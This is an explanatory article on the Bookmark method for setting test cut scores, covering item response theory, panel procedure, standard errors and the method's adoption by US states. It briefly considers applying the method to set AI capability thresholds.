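# The Bookmark method of setting cut scores, and whether it could place AI capability triggers

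## What is a cut score, and how does item response theory place test items on a scale?

The Bookmark method is a way to decide what score on a test counts as a pass. A panel of judges works through a booklet of the test's questions, ordered from easiest to hardest. Each judge marks the point after which someone who only just deserves to pass would probably no longer answer correctly, and a statistical model converts that mark into a score. Three testing specialists, Lewis, Mitzel and Green, introduced the method in 1996, and many US states soon adopted it for school examinations. Researchers now fit the same kind of model to tests of AI systems. In principle, a Bookmark panel could help decide when a system's dangerous capabilities require stronger safeguards, though nobody appears to have published an attempt.

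### Cut scores and the people who set them

A cut score is the point on a score scale that separates one category from the next. A licensing examination needs one, between pass and fail. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US government's survey of what schoolchildren know, needs three, one at the bottom of each of its Basic, Proficient and Advanced levels.

Standard setting is the structured procedure by which a panel of judges recommends a cut score. The recommendation goes to a body such as a state board of education or a medical board, which may accept, adjust or reject it (Cizek, Bunch and Koons, 2004, *Setting Performance Standards*). Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, call the panel's figure provisional and the one policymakers adopt operational. They suggest panels of 10 to 15 judges, and in schools these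 are mostly teachers who know the subject and the pupils.

Policymakers have reason to adjust the cut score, because wherever it is set, some people who deserve to pass will fail and some who deserve to fail will pass. Moving it reduces one group and enlarges the other. Zieky and Perie observe that it is easy to say which mistake is worse on a test that licenses airline pilots. On a school reading test, the answer depends on values, and reasonable people disagree.

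Early writers on standard setting often assumed that there was a correct cut score for judges to find. By the late 1970s critics were attacking that assumption. Cizek (1996), in *Setting Passing Scores*, recounts the sharpest attack, in which the statistician Gene Glass called standard setting "judgmental, capricious, and essentially unexamined". Most specialists now accept that it is judgmental but deny that it is capricious. MacCann and Stanley (2006), in *The Use of Rasch Modeling To Improve Standard Setting*, argue that standards are arbitrary in an obvious sense, but that a good procedure should still classify the same type of student in the same way across occasions, tests and panels. Such consistency is a weaker goal than finding the correct score, but other people can check it by convening a second panel.

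Judges usually work from a performance level description, a written statement of what examinees in a category know and can do. Under NAEP's description for reading at age nine or ten, a Basic pupil should grasp the overall meaning of a text and make simple inferences, and a Proficient pupil should also draw conclusions and connect the text to experience. Cizek and colleagues note that a vague description doesn't help judges, while a very detailed one will be false of many of the people it covers, since two examinees can reach the same total score by getting different questions right.

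The judges use the description to imagine a borderline examinee, a test taker who only just belongs in the higher category. The cut score has to fall where the weakest Proficient pupil and the strongest Basic pupil become indistinguishable, so imagining the average Proficient pupil would not help. The idea of a borderline examinee goes back at least to Leo Nedelsky, who in 1954 asked judges to think of an "F-D student", one on the border between a failing grade and the lowest pass.

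Before Bookmark, the most widely used way of setting a cut score was the Angoff method. William Angoff sketched it in a 1971 handbook chapter, later reissued as *Scales, Norms, and Equivalent Scores* (1984), and the version that became popular comes from a footnote. Each judge estimates, for each test item, the chance that a borderline examinee would answer correctly. The sum of those chances is the judge's cut score, and the panel's cut score is the average across judges. In Cizek's example, 13 judges rated ten items, and their second-round ratings averaged 73.8 per cent, which rounds up to a pass mark of eight out of ten. A 1993 report for the National Academy of Education called the method "fundamentally flawed", partly because people may be unable to form a stable idea of a borderline examinee. Cizek thought this claim had received little empirical testing. If it is right, it also counts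 against Bookmark, which relies on the same imagined examinee. A narrower criticism is that judges estimate the chances poorly. *The Bookmark Procedure for Setting Cut-Scores and Finalizing Performance Standards* (Lin, 2006) cites research in which judges expected too much success on hard items and too little on easy ones. Bookmark responded to this problem by taking item difficulty from data and asking judges only how far up the order of difficulty a borderline examinee would get.

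### One item, one curve

Ordering test items by difficulty requires a measure of difficulty that does not depend on who took the test. Item response theory (IRT) provides one through a family of statistical models that give an examinee's chance of success on an item based on the examinee's ability and the item's properties.

MacCann and Stanley analysed a 50-item mathematics test that was compulsory for 15- and 16-year-olds in New South Wales. According to their model, a student who scored 30 marks on the whole test had a 21 per cent chance of getting Item 2 right. The chance was 49 per cent at 40 marks, 72 per cent at 45 and 94 per cent at 49. A graph of this chance against ability is a stretched S, flat at both ends and steepest in the middle, called the item characteristic curve. The curve for an easier item is further to the left.

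Ability here means a position on the model's scale, not inborn talent. The National Council on Measurement in Education, the US body for testing specialists, calls it a theoretical value in its *Assessment Glossary*. Testers cannot observe it directly, so they use the model to infer it from right and wrong answers.

The simplest curve comes from the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960:

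P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

P is the chance of a correct answer, θ (theta) is the examinee's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and e is a constant, about 2.718. P depends only on the gap between θ and b. Suppose an examinee with an ability of 1.0 answers three items.

| Item | Difficulty (b) | Gap (θ − b) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | 2.0 | 88% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| C | 2.0 | −1.0 | 27% |

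Adding the three chances gives an expected score of 1.77 marks out of 3. Doing the same for every item on a test gives the expected total at any ability, and this is how a cut score on the ability scale is converted into a number of marks.

The unit of the scale is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. An examinee one logit above an item has odds of about 2.7 to 1 of answering it correctly, or a 73 per cent chance. The zero point is a convention. MacCann and Stanley's software puts it at the average difficulty of the items, and most estimates then fall between −4 and +4. Readers can therefore interpret an ability of 1.0 only if they know which items were used to set the zero point.

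Rasch curves all have the same slope. The two-parameter model lets the slope vary by adding a discrimination, a:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* from the testing company ETS explains discrimination as how sharply an item separates generally strong test takers from generally weak ones. If item B had a discrimination of 2, our examinee's chance of answering it correctly would rise from 62 to 73 per cent; with a discrimination of 0.5, it would fall to 56 per cent. Curves with different slopes cross, so the item that is harder for weak examinees can be easier for strong ones. This cannot happen under the Rasch model, because it gives all items the same slope.

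Multiple-choice questions raise a further difficulty, since someone who knows nothing can still guess. The three-parameter model adds a floor, c:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

With four options c might be about 0.25. Item C with that floor and a discrimination of 1 would give our examinee a 45 per cent chance instead of 27. The floor also changes the meaning of b. In the first two models b is the ability at which the chance of success is 50 per cent, but with c at 0.25 the chance at that point is 62.5 per cent. (Some authors, Cizek and colleagues among them, multiply a by a constant of 1.7, so discriminations from different studies need care.)

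*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) sets out both sides of an old dispute over which model to use. Rasch's followers hold that an item with a slope that differs from the others is measuring something else and should be removed. Their opponents would keep the item and model its slope, arguing that real items differ. The Rasch model has the large practical advantage that the total score contains everything the answers reveal about ability, so everyone with 42 marks gets the same estimate. In the two-parameter model, the estimate also depends on which 42 items were right.

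### Placing an item at a point

Ability and difficulty share a scale, so it is tempting to say that item B simply sits at 0.5. But its curve stretches over the whole scale, and 0.5 is only the place where an examinee has an even chance. Turning the Rasch formula round gives the ability that goes with any other chance:

θ = b + ln(P / (1 − P))

A test-taker needs an ability of 1.21 to have a 67 per cent chance of getting item B right, and 1.89 to have an 80 per cent chance. All three figures are correct for the same item, so to give it one location, somebody has to choose a chance of success, known as the response probability. This choice has caused a good deal of trouble for the Bookmark method.

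MacCann and Stanley used the same formula to check the ratings of six teachers who had judged their test by the Angoff method. Each rating is the estimated chance that a borderline student answers an item correctly, so it implies an ability for that student, which in turn implies a total score. The teachers' average rating of 0.91 on Item 1 implied a cut score of 41.4 marks out of 50, while their 0.82 on Item 2 implied 46.8. Across all 50 items, the implied cut scores ran from 37 to 49, although the teachers were supposed to have the same borderline student in mind for every item. Part of that spread arises because small differences between ratings near 1 imply large differences in ability. For example, changing a rating from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the implied ability by 0.7 logits. This does not explain the high cut score from Item 2, which resulted from the teachers underestimating how hard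 the item was.

### What the models take for granted

Calibration estimates the properties of items, including their difficulty, from the responses of many examinees. MacCann and Stanley used a random sample of 10,000 students out of about 78,000. When the model fits, an item's estimated difficulty should be about the same whichever examinees supply the data, and an examinee's estimated ability should be about the same whichever calibrated items she answers. Both results depend on assumptions about the test.

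One assumption is unidimensionality, which means that a single ability accounts for performance on all items. A mathematics test full of long word problems may violate it. A fluent reader with weak algebra and a poor reader with strong algebra will find different questions hard, so no single order of difficulty is right for both of them.

Local independence is the assumption that, among examinees of the same ability, success on one item does not change the chance of success on another. A common violation is a set of five questions about one reading passage, since anyone who misreads the passage is likely to miss several. If a model treats the five answers as separate evidence, its estimate of the examinee's ability will seem more precise than it is.

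How confident we can be in an ability estimate depends on information, the amount that a response to an item narrows down the estimate. For a Rasch item, this equals P × (1 − P). It is greatest, at 0.25, when the examinee has an even chance of answering correctly, and falls to about 0.05 when her chance is 95 per cent, because an expected success barely changes the estimate. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. Items A, B and C leave our examinee with a standard error of about 1.4 logits, which is far too large to classify anyone. Twenty-five items at her level would reduce it to 0.4. A test used to decide who is above a cut score therefore needs many items with difficulties near that score.

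Much of this would be unnecessary if each examinee answered every item correctly up to some level of difficulty and every harder item incorrectly. The sociologist Louis Guttman described this ideal pattern, now called a Guttman scalogram, in the 1940s. Under this pattern, an examinee's total score would show exactly which items they had answered correctly. The chance of success on each item would jump from zero to one at a single ability, so its curve would be a vertical step and nobody would need to choose a response probability.

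Real answers do not follow Guttman's rule perfectly. People slip on easy questions, guess hard ones correctly, and have uneven knowledge. Even a test that fits the Rasch model perfectly will produce violations, because an examinee with a 27 per cent chance of solving an item will sometimes solve it. Under local independence, we can multiply the chances in the table, which gives the examinee there about an 18 per cent chance of breaking the rule, for example by missing item B and solving item C. With 50 items, a pattern with no violations would be surprising. A judge who marks one place in an ordered list is therefore marking where success stops being likely enough, and the examinee will still get some later items right and some earlier ones wrong.

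### Capability triggers

AI developers and regulators face a similar problem when they write rules for systems that do not yet exist. A capability trigger is a level of AI capability that, once reached, obliges a developer or regulator to act, perhaps by tightening security around a model, restricting who may use it or holding back its release. Triggers tie safeguards to what a system can do, and settle the response before there is a finished product to argue over. They are usually written in words. For example, a system might cross one if it could give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. The measurement theorist Michael Kane, whom Cizek and colleagues quote, distinguishes a performance standard, which is the desired level of competence described as a concept, from the passing score that puts it into operation. A trigger in words is a performance standard in Kane's sense.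 Evaluations produce scores, and Truong and Koyejo argue that one can treat AI models as test takers and benchmark questions as test items. Somebody must still decide which score amounts to serious help, knowing that a figure set too high lets a dangerous system through and one set too low burdens a harmless one. Choosing that figure is a cut-score problem, with an imagined AI system in place of the borderline examinee.

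## How does a Bookmark panel reach a cut score?

Lewis, Mitzel and Green presented the Bookmark method at a 1996 conference of state school officials in Phoenix, as Engelhard (2007) records in *Evaluating Bookmark Judgments*. They and their colleagues filled in the details over the next five years, in a manual and several papers that Lin later reviewed. Statisticians have to finish their work before the panel meets. A full meeting lasts four days. Staff train the group leaders on the first day, the whole panel sets its cut scores on the second and third, and selected members write up what those cut scores mean on the fourth.

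### From responses to a booklet

Their part begins with calibration, which needs answers from many people who have already taken the test items. This requirement can rule the method out. Ahn and Ahn (2007), in *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination*, preferred Bookmark to the Angoff method in theory, but thought Angoff was more realistic for that examination because IRT could not be applied to it.

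Once each item has a difficulty, b, the statisticians choose a response probability (RP) and compute the item's location, which under the Rasch model is b + ln(RP / (1 − RP)). Most panels use 67 per cent, for reasons that specialists dispute, and *Setting a standard for low reading proficiency* (2021) still gives it as the typical value. Since ln(0.67/0.33) is 0.71, every Rasch item's location is 0.71 logits above its difficulty, and the order of the items stays the same.

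The table shows a hypothetical test of ten Rasch items, taken by examinees whose abilities have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one logit. The last column converts each location to a reporting scale with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. Testing programmes do this to avoid negative or decimal scores, and it doesn't affect who passes.

| Item | Difficulty (b) | Location at RP67 | Reporting scale |
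|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −0.79 | 421 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −0.29 | 471 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0.11 | 511 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 0.41 | 541 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.71 | 571 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 1.11 | 611 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 1.41 | 641 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 1.81 | 681 |
| 9 | 1.6 | 2.31 | 731 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.91 | 791 |

If the items differ in discrimination, the 0.71 must be divided by each item's discrimination, which can change the order. With a discrimination of 0.5, item 6 would have a location of 1.82 and drop from sixth place to eighth. Cizek and colleagues advise ordering the items by b under any model, but this gives the right order only when the items have equal discrimination. Han (2012), in *Fixing the c Parameter in the Three-Parameter Logistic Model*, lists ordering by b alone among the common misuses of that model.

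The ordered item booklet has one item per page. Cizek and colleagues reproduce page 35 of a booklet from a high-school reading test in a Midwestern state. The page has a multiple-choice question about a passage on Yellowstone, with an asterisk beside the correct option. The text above the question gives its number in the original test (22) and the ability needed for a 67 per cent chance of answering it correctly (1.725). The judges read the passages in a separate booklet. Most panels work from a complete test form, so that they see the test the cut score will apply to, but the designers may add or drop items as long as the booklet covers the same content.

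The booklet comes with an item map, which lists the items in order, with the location of each and the part of the curriculum it tests. The map also has space for the judge to note what each item measures, why it is harder than the one before, and where she put her bookmark in each round.

Cizek and colleagues compare the judge's task to a classic psychophysics experiment in which a light or sound changes gradually and the subject reports when she first notices a difference. The judge knows that each page is at least as hard as the last, and looks for the point where the difference in difficulty begins to matter.

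### Questions worth more than one mark

A constructed-response item, for which the examinee writes an answer and can earn partial marks, appears in the booklet once for each score point above zero. Each of its pages shows the question, the marking rubric and a sample answer that earned the score for that page. Cizek and colleagues take an example from a national reading test for 11-year-olds in Great Britain. The test had 27 multiple-choice items, seven written items worth two marks each and three worth three marks each, so its 37 items fill 50 pages.

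The location of a score point is the ability at which an examinee has a 67 per cent chance of earning that score or a higher one. The definition has to include higher scores because the chance of earning exactly one mark out of two rises with ability and then falls as stronger examinees start to earn both.

To find these locations, statisticians use a partial-credit model, which gives each step from one mark to the next its own difficulty. For a two-mark question with step difficulties d₁ and d₂, the model assigns a weight to each possible score:

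- no marks: 1
- one mark: e^(θ − d₁)
- two marks: e^(2θ − d₁ − d₂)

The chance of each score is its weight divided by the sum of all three weights. Suppose we add to our test a two-mark question with step difficulties of 0 and 1. An examinee has a 67 per cent chance of at least one mark at an ability of 0.30, and a 67 per cent chance of both marks at 1.85. The question's first page would therefore come between items 3 and 4, and its second between items 8 and 9. A judge who puts her bookmark on item 7 expects the borderline student to earn the first mark but not the second.

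### The adjustment for guessing

Multiple-choice items bring back the guessing floor, c. Solving the three-parameter model for ability gives:

location = b + (1/a) × ln((RP − c) / (1 − RP))

(Versions of the model that multiply a by 1.7 do so here as well.) For a four-option item with a discrimination of 1 and a floor of 0.25, only 0.24 is added to b, because guessing lets examinees reach a 67 per cent chance of a correct answer at a lower ability.

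Bookmark's developers calibrate the items with the three-parameter model but set c to zero in this formula when they compute the locations, which puts our four-option item back at b + 0.71. Lin quotes their reason, which is that judges should consider what a student ought to know and ignore what she might gain by guessing. Han gives the more technical reason that the usual argument for a two-thirds response probability depends on c, so without the adjustment it would produce different response probabilities for items with different floors.

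The adjustment for guessing creates a mismatch between the booklet and the test. At the adjusted location, an examinee's chance of success on the real item is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.67, or 75 per cent. A judge who imagines the borderline student choosing among four options will think the student reaches 67 per cent at an ability 0.47 logits below the location in the booklet. That judge will place the bookmark too far into the booklet and set a cut score as much as 0.47 logits too high. The adjustment works as intended only if judges can imagine the student answering without guessing.

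Peter Baldwin challenged the adjustment in *A Problem with the Bookmark Procedure's Correction for Guessing* (*Educational Measurement: Issues and Practice*, 2021). Han had already objected that the adjustment can put items in the wrong order. Suppose that guessing is impossible on item 6 of our test but that item 7 has a floor of 0.25. The booklet still places item 7 later. But on the real test, an examinee with an ability of 1.11 has a 67 per cent chance of getting item 6 right and a 70 per cent chance on item 7, so item 7 is easier for her.

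Han would accept the adjustment where the floors are close to zero and nearly equal, but the multiple-choice tests he analysed did not meet those conditions. On a state geometry test with 31 four-option items and 6,123 examinees, the estimated floors averaged 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.09, and two of them were only about 0.09. The floors vary partly because they depend on the wrong options. Han imagines a student who is asked how many primes there are below 20 and gets nine because she wrongly counts 1 as a prime. If nine is among the options, she chooses it and is wrong, but if the options are 0, 1, 8, 20 and 190, she can work out that the answer must be 8.

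Han proposes fixing every item's floor at one divided by the number of options. On a test where all the items have four options, 67 per cent in the booklet would then correspond to 75 per cent on every real item, and the items would be in the right order. The judges would still need to know which of the two percentages to think about. Han's data are examinees' answers, so we cannot tell from them how far the adjustment moves an actual panel's cut score.

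### The judges and their question

The developers want at least 18 judges for each subject and school grade, and recommend 24. A Bookmark panel needs more judges than Zieky and Perie suggest for standard setting in general because it splits into three or four groups of five to seven. Lin says the members should represent the state's regions, ethnic groups, income levels and types of community. In training, staff explain the purpose of the test, the curriculum, the performance level descriptions and what the results will mean for pupils, teachers and schools. The judges then take the test themselves and go through the rubrics for the written questions.

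Sources differ on when to write the detailed level descriptions. Cizek and colleagues want a separate committee to write them before the panel meets. In South Carolina, educators completed the description of the lowest level of third-grade reading at a meeting in February 2017, and a panel recommended the cut score above that level through three Bookmark rounds, according to the South Carolina Department of Education's *2017 grade 3 reading sc ready standard setting report* (2017). In the developers' version, panel members start from general descriptions and write the detailed ones on the fourth day, by summarising the skills needed for the items before the bookmark. Descriptions written this way are bound to fit the cut score, so the fit is not evidence that the panel put the score in the right place.

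For each page, the judge asks whether a borderline examinee has at least a 67 per cent chance of answering the item correctly, or of earning that mark. She places her bookmark on the first page where she thinks the chance is lower. If the test has several cut scores, she continues from there to place the next bookmark.

An examinee's chance of answering correctly falls gradually through the booklet. On our test, an examinee with an ability of 1.11 has a 93 per cent chance on item 1, 75 per cent on item 5, 67 per cent on item 6, 60 per cent on item 7 and 50 per cent on item 8. A judge who has this examinee in mind and puts her bookmark on item 7 is distinguishing a 67 per cent chance from a 60 per cent chance. In a 50-page booklet, the chances on neighbouring items will usually be even closer.

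### Three rounds

In the first round, the small groups go through the booklet and discuss what each item measures and what makes it harder than the one before. Each judge then places a bookmark independently. Suppose the five judges in one group place their bookmarks on items 4, 6, 7, 7 and 9 of our test.

In the second round, each judge first copies the others' bookmarks into her own booklet. The group then focuses on the items between the first bookmark and the last. Here those are items 4 to 8, because everyone agrees that the borderline student should master items 1 to 3 and need not master items 9 and 10. The judges then independently place their bookmarks again, and the median becomes the group's recommendation.

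In the third round, the groups come together and staff present impact data, the percentage of examinees who would fall into each category if the panel adopted each group's median. If the abilities on our test follow a normal curve, a cut score of 1.11 would pass 13 per cent of examinees. After a whole-panel discussion, each judge places a final bookmark. In our example, the five judges make up the whole panel and finish on items 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8.

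Korea's first Bookmark panel, which set a basic standard for third-year elementary pupils in 2002, added a stage before the full meeting. Ahn and Ahn report that pairs of small groups merged and marked their booklets again, to stop one forceful person from dominating a small group's discussion. Such panels included parents as well as teachers, professors, researchers and administrators.

Judges do move closer together over the rounds. In the developers' results, which Lin reproduces, the small groups' medians differ most in the first round and much less in the second, with little change in the third. But judges may converge for reasons other than a better understanding of the items. Lin cites Cizek's warning that discussion and impact data pull the result of any standard-setting method towards examinees' current performance. Impact data would give judges who were about to fail 87 per cent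 of examinees by accident a chance to reconsider, but the same figure might lead judges who meant to be demanding to lower their standard. An agency that wants to raise expectations could reasonably show impact data only after judges have placed their final bookmarks.

### Two ways to read the bookmark

The median of 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8 is item 7. A median limits the influence of any one judge. Here it would still be item 7 if the judge who chose item 8 had chosen item 10. Somebody must then convert the panel's page into an ability.

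Lin sets the cut score at the location of the item just before the bookmark, the last one the borderline student should master. On our test that is item 6, so the cut score is 1.11, or 611 on the reporting scale. Ahn and Ahn use the location of the marked item itself. In their account, the panel summarises the items before the bookmark to describe what a basic pupil can do, so the marked item is the first she need not master. On our test that is item 7, so the cut score is 1.41, or 641. Cizek and colleagues, like Lin, have judges put the marker on the page after the last mastered item, but their general description of the conversion refers only to a 67 per cent chance on "the item", which could mean either item.

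Both figures are defensible readings of the same judgment. By marking item 7, the panel has said that the borderline student has at least a 67 per cent chance of answering item 6 correctly and less than that on item 7. Every ability from 1.11 up to just below 1.41 satisfies both conditions. Lin's convention takes the bottom of this range and Ahn and Ahn's takes the top, which matters when judging whether Bookmark cut scores are too low. In our example, 13 per cent of examinees pass under Lin's convention and 8 per cent under Ahn and Ahn's. The difference would be smaller in a longer booklet with items closer together, but a report of a Bookmark study should still state which convention the panel's staff used.

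A simplified version of the method, which Buckendahl and colleagues used in 2002 and Lin describes, skips the conversion and counts the items before the bookmark. They ordered the items by the percentage of pupils who had answered each one correctly in a pilot test. They then asked teachers to mark the point where a barely proficient student would probably get every item before it right and every item after it wrong. Each teacher's cut score was the number of items before that point, and the panel's was the average. Our five judges consider 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7 items mastered, so this procedure would give a cut score of 5.8 marks.

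Cizek and colleagues warn against counting. It would be correct if examinees' answers followed Guttman's ideal pattern, but under the Rasch model they do not. An examinee with an ability of 1.11 has an expected total of 6.6 marks out of ten, found by adding up her chances of success on each item. She can expect to lose about 1.1 marks on the first six items and gain about 1.7 on the four after the bookmark. At an ability of 1.41, the expected total is 7.1. If the testing programme rounds up, the pass mark is seven under Lin's convention and eight under Ahn and Ahn's.

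### How closely the groups agree

Bookmark reports usually give a standard error for the cut score, meant to show how much the score would vary with different judges. By the end of the second round, judges in the same group have spent hours persuading one another, so 24 bookmarks should not be treated as 24 independent opinions. The developers treat each small group as a single observation because the groups have not yet met one another. The simplest calculation divides the standard deviation of the groups' second-round medians by the square root of the number of groups.

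Suppose a larger panel divides into four groups for our test. Three groups set a cut score of 1.11, and the fourth, which places its bookmark one item later, sets 1.41. The standard deviation of the four cut scores is 0.15, and dividing by two gives a standard error of 0.075 logits, or 7.5 points on the reporting scale. This is close to the results from real panels in the developers' studies that Lin cites, where average standard errors were typically between 0.07 and 0.08 standard deviations of the score scale.

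Lin infers from such small standard errors that the true cut score must be close by, while conceding that nobody can be sure where it lies. This inference is too strong, even if a true cut score exists. All the groups use the same booklet and response probability, and the same staff train them. If any of these biases the judges, it biases every group in the same direction, so the standard error stays small. In our example, switching between the two conventions moves the cut score by 0.30 logits, four times the standard error, but does not change the standard error. The standard error also leaves out uncertainty in the item difficulties and in each examinee's score.

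The standard error is rough even as a measure of agreement, because it is calculated from only three or four group medians. With four groups, a standard error of 0.075 gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.24 logits on either side of the average, rather than the 0.15 given by the usual rule of two standard errors. The standard error also comes from the second round, while the official cut score comes from the third. By then the groups have talked to one another, so their medians are no longer independent.

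Engelhard (2008), in *Standard Errors for Performance Standards based on Bookmark Judgments*, calculated the uncertainty another way, using an extended Rasch model that treats each judge's bookmarks as ratings of all the items and allows some judges to be more severe than others. He applied it to 21 judges who set three cut scores on Michigan's third-grade mathematics test with a modified Bookmark procedure. Over the three rounds, the standard errors of the two lower cut scores hardly changed, but the standard error of the highest rose from 0.15 to 0.25, so further discussion does not always make a cut score more certain. These figures are in the units of Engelhard's model and cannot be compared directly with the 0.07 to 0.08 from the developers' studies. They may also be too small, because a judge who places one bookmark fixes her ratings of many items at once, and a model that treats those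 ratings as separate pieces of evidence will overstate how much information they provide.

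## Why did so many US states adopt the method?

Bookmark came from CTB/McGraw-Hill, a company that sold tests to states. The company began as the California Test Bureau and grew into the testing division of the publisher McGraw-Hill. According to Education Week (1999), its founder, Ethel Clark, advertised her first test on penny postcards to 25 large school districts and waited nearly a year before Kansas City ordered 20,000 copies.

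By 2003, seven years after the Phoenix conference, 31 states had used Bookmark to set cut scores. Lin takes that count from Wisconsin's education department. In *Matching the Judgmental Task with Standard Setting Panelist Expertise*, Ferrara, Perie and Johnson give the same number from a 2005 count by Perie.

### What a state got

CTB/McGraw-Hill's *Wisconsin Knowledge and Concepts Examinations Standard Setting Technical Report* (2003) describes a typical purchase. Over four days in February 2003, about 230 judges met in Madison to set three cut scores on each of 15 tests, covering five subjects in grades 4, 8 and 10. The state recruited the judges and answered their questions about policy. CTB staff prepared the booklets, trained the judges, led the sessions, entered the bookmarks into a database and wrote the report. McGraw-Hill held a trademark on the procedure's name.

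The company also reported on a Bookmark panel in Alaska in 2001 and another in Oregon in 2007. A state that hired CTB for its testing programme could get its cut scores from the same supplier, which had a manual and experienced staff. This probably helped the method spread, although we can't tell from these reports how many states chose it for that reason.

Bookmark also suited the tests that states were giving. Wisconsin needed 45 cut scores. An Angoff judge with 60 items and three cut scores has to make 180 estimates in each round, while a Bookmark judge places three bookmarks. The time saved is proportionally smaller, because the Bookmark judge still has to study every page of the booklet. Wisconsin scheduled nearly seven hours for this before anyone placed a bookmark.

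Written questions were another reason for states to switch. William Angoff designed his method for multiple-choice items, and Lin says it works less well for questions worth several marks. A single bookmark covers both kinds of question. Wisconsin's booklets contained 58 to 75 score points, but a booklet can hold up to 110, so statisticians can combine several forms of a test if they have put all the items on one scale.

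Bookmark requires calibration, which ruled it out for Korea's medical examination. This was a smaller obstacle for states, because tens of thousands of pupils took their tests and many states already used IRT to score them. Ferrara and colleagues suggest that some specialists prefer Bookmark because it lets the whole testing programme run on IRT. Bookmark does add time at the end, because its panel needs data from pupils who have taken the test, while an Angoff panel can meet before then.

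### What No Child Left Behind required

The obvious explanation for Bookmark's success is the No Child Left Behind Act, signed in January 2002. It required every state to test reading and mathematics each year in grades 3 to 8 and once in high school, starting no later than the 2005–06 school year. Science tests followed two years later, once each in elementary, middle and high school. States had to sort pupils into at least three achievement levels, Basic, Proficient and Advanced. They could decide how demanding each level was, but they also had to take part in NAEP so that outsiders could compare their standards with a national test.

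These rules required each state to set at least 34 cut scores. Seven grades of reading and mathematics make 14 tests, science adds three, and each test needs two cut scores to separate three levels. A state with four levels, as Wisconsin had, would need 51. The results also had to make sense from one grade to the next, since parents would reasonably ask why most pupils were Proficient in fourth grade and few were in fifth. In Wisconsin, judges from different grades met after the last round to compare the percentages their cut scores would produce.

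In 2002 only 19 states and the District of Columbia tested reading and mathematics in all the grades named in the No Child Left Behind Act. The other states had to write tests and set cut scores, and Bookmark could produce many cut scores quickly.

### What the dates show

However, the Act came too late to explain how the spread began. Alaska had used Bookmark by 2001 for an exam required for high school graduation. The count of 31 states dates from May 2003 at the latest, about 16 months after the Act became law and more than two years before its first testing deadline. Few states could have written, tried out and calibrated a new test in those 16 months. Some may have convened panels to fit their existing tests to the Act's three levels, but the count doesn't separate those states from earlier adopters.

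The Wisconsin panel met a year after the Act, but it worked on tests of an older design. They covered one grade at each stage of schooling, as federal law had required since the Improving America's Schools Act of 1994, and they included social studies, which No Child Left Behind did not require. The 1994 law also called for three levels of performance, so well before 2002 states needed a way to set several cut scores on one test, whereas the older methods mostly assumed a single line between pass and fail. Cizek and colleagues describe a broader change in the same period, in which testing programmes began to report which of several levels a pupil had reached, with NAEP as an early and prominent example.

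The second count is also informative. Both counts include any state that had ever used Bookmark, so the total could rise but not fall. If Perie counted afresh in 2005, no new state had taken up the method in the two years when states were busiest preparing for the Act. (She may have repeated the earlier figure, in which case we learn nothing about those years.)

The Act could still have led states that already used Bookmark to use it for more tests. For example, it required annual English tests for pupils learning English. CTB/McGraw-Hill's *Oregon English Language Proficiency Assessments Preliminary Technical Report for Bookmark Standard Setting* (2007) covers a panel for such tests in reading, writing, listening and speaking, from kindergarten to grade 11. On this evidence, the Act probably did more to increase the number of Bookmark panels within states than to bring in new states, and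 its effect on the first wave of adoption was small at most.

### The evidence that Bookmark was as good as Angoff

States would have had little reason to switch if Bookmark panels produced strange results. In 2002, Buckendahl, Smith, Impara and Plake carried out the main independent comparison. They tested their simplified version of Bookmark, which orders items by the percentage of pupils who answered correctly instead of by item response theory (IRT). Eleven teachers used it to set a cut score on a 69-item mathematics test for seventh-graders. Another 12 used a yes/no version of the Angoff method, in which each teacher pictured a barely proficient pupil they had taught and judged whether that pupil would get each item right. Both panels then saw data on pupils' performance and judged again. Lin reports the results.

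| | Yes/no Angoff | Simplified Bookmark |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 12 | 11 |
| Mean cut score (out of 69) | 33.42 | 35.64 |
| Standard deviation across teachers | 10.96 | 8.66 |

The two groups were about equally confident in their cut scores and comfortable with the process, but the Bookmark teachers finished sooner. Lin concludes that the study provides some evidence that Bookmark is more efficient and more accurate.

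The time saving is plausible, but the panels were too small to support the claim about accuracy. If we treat the teachers' judgments as independent, the difference of 2.22 marks between the means has a standard error of about 4.1. Bookmark's true average cut score could therefore be anywhere from about 6 marks below Angoff's to 11 marks above it. The standard deviations of 10.96 and 8.66 could also easily differ by chance in groups of 11 and 12. Even a real reduction in spread would show only that the teachers agreed more closely.

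Another problem with using this result to support what the states did is that Buckendahl and colleagues' test was entirely multiple-choice, and the teachers set only one cut score. The states wanted Bookmark for tests with mixed formats and several cut scores. They also used it with IRT locations and a response probability, neither of which the study used.

Later work outside schools had similar results. In *Cross Validating Modified Angoff and Bookmark Standard Setting*, Olsen and Smith (2008) had separate panels of experts set cut scores for the same 120-item multiple-choice examination for home inspectors. The two methods produced very similar cut scores and similar standard errors.

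Kentucky set standards for the same tests using three procedures, including Bookmark, and Green, Trimble and Lewis reported in 2003 that the standards differed. Ferrara and colleagues cite their work as evidence that Bookmark can produce lower cut scores than other methods. Green and Lewis had helped invent Bookmark, so they had no obvious motive to make it look lenient.

Bookmark's leniency could have helped to keep it in use, but it's a poor explanation for how the method spread. A low cut score would make it easier to reach No Child Left Behind's target of making every pupil Proficient by 2014. But the early adopters chose Bookmark before that target existed, and the Kentucky comparison appeared only in 2003, when the count had already reached 31.

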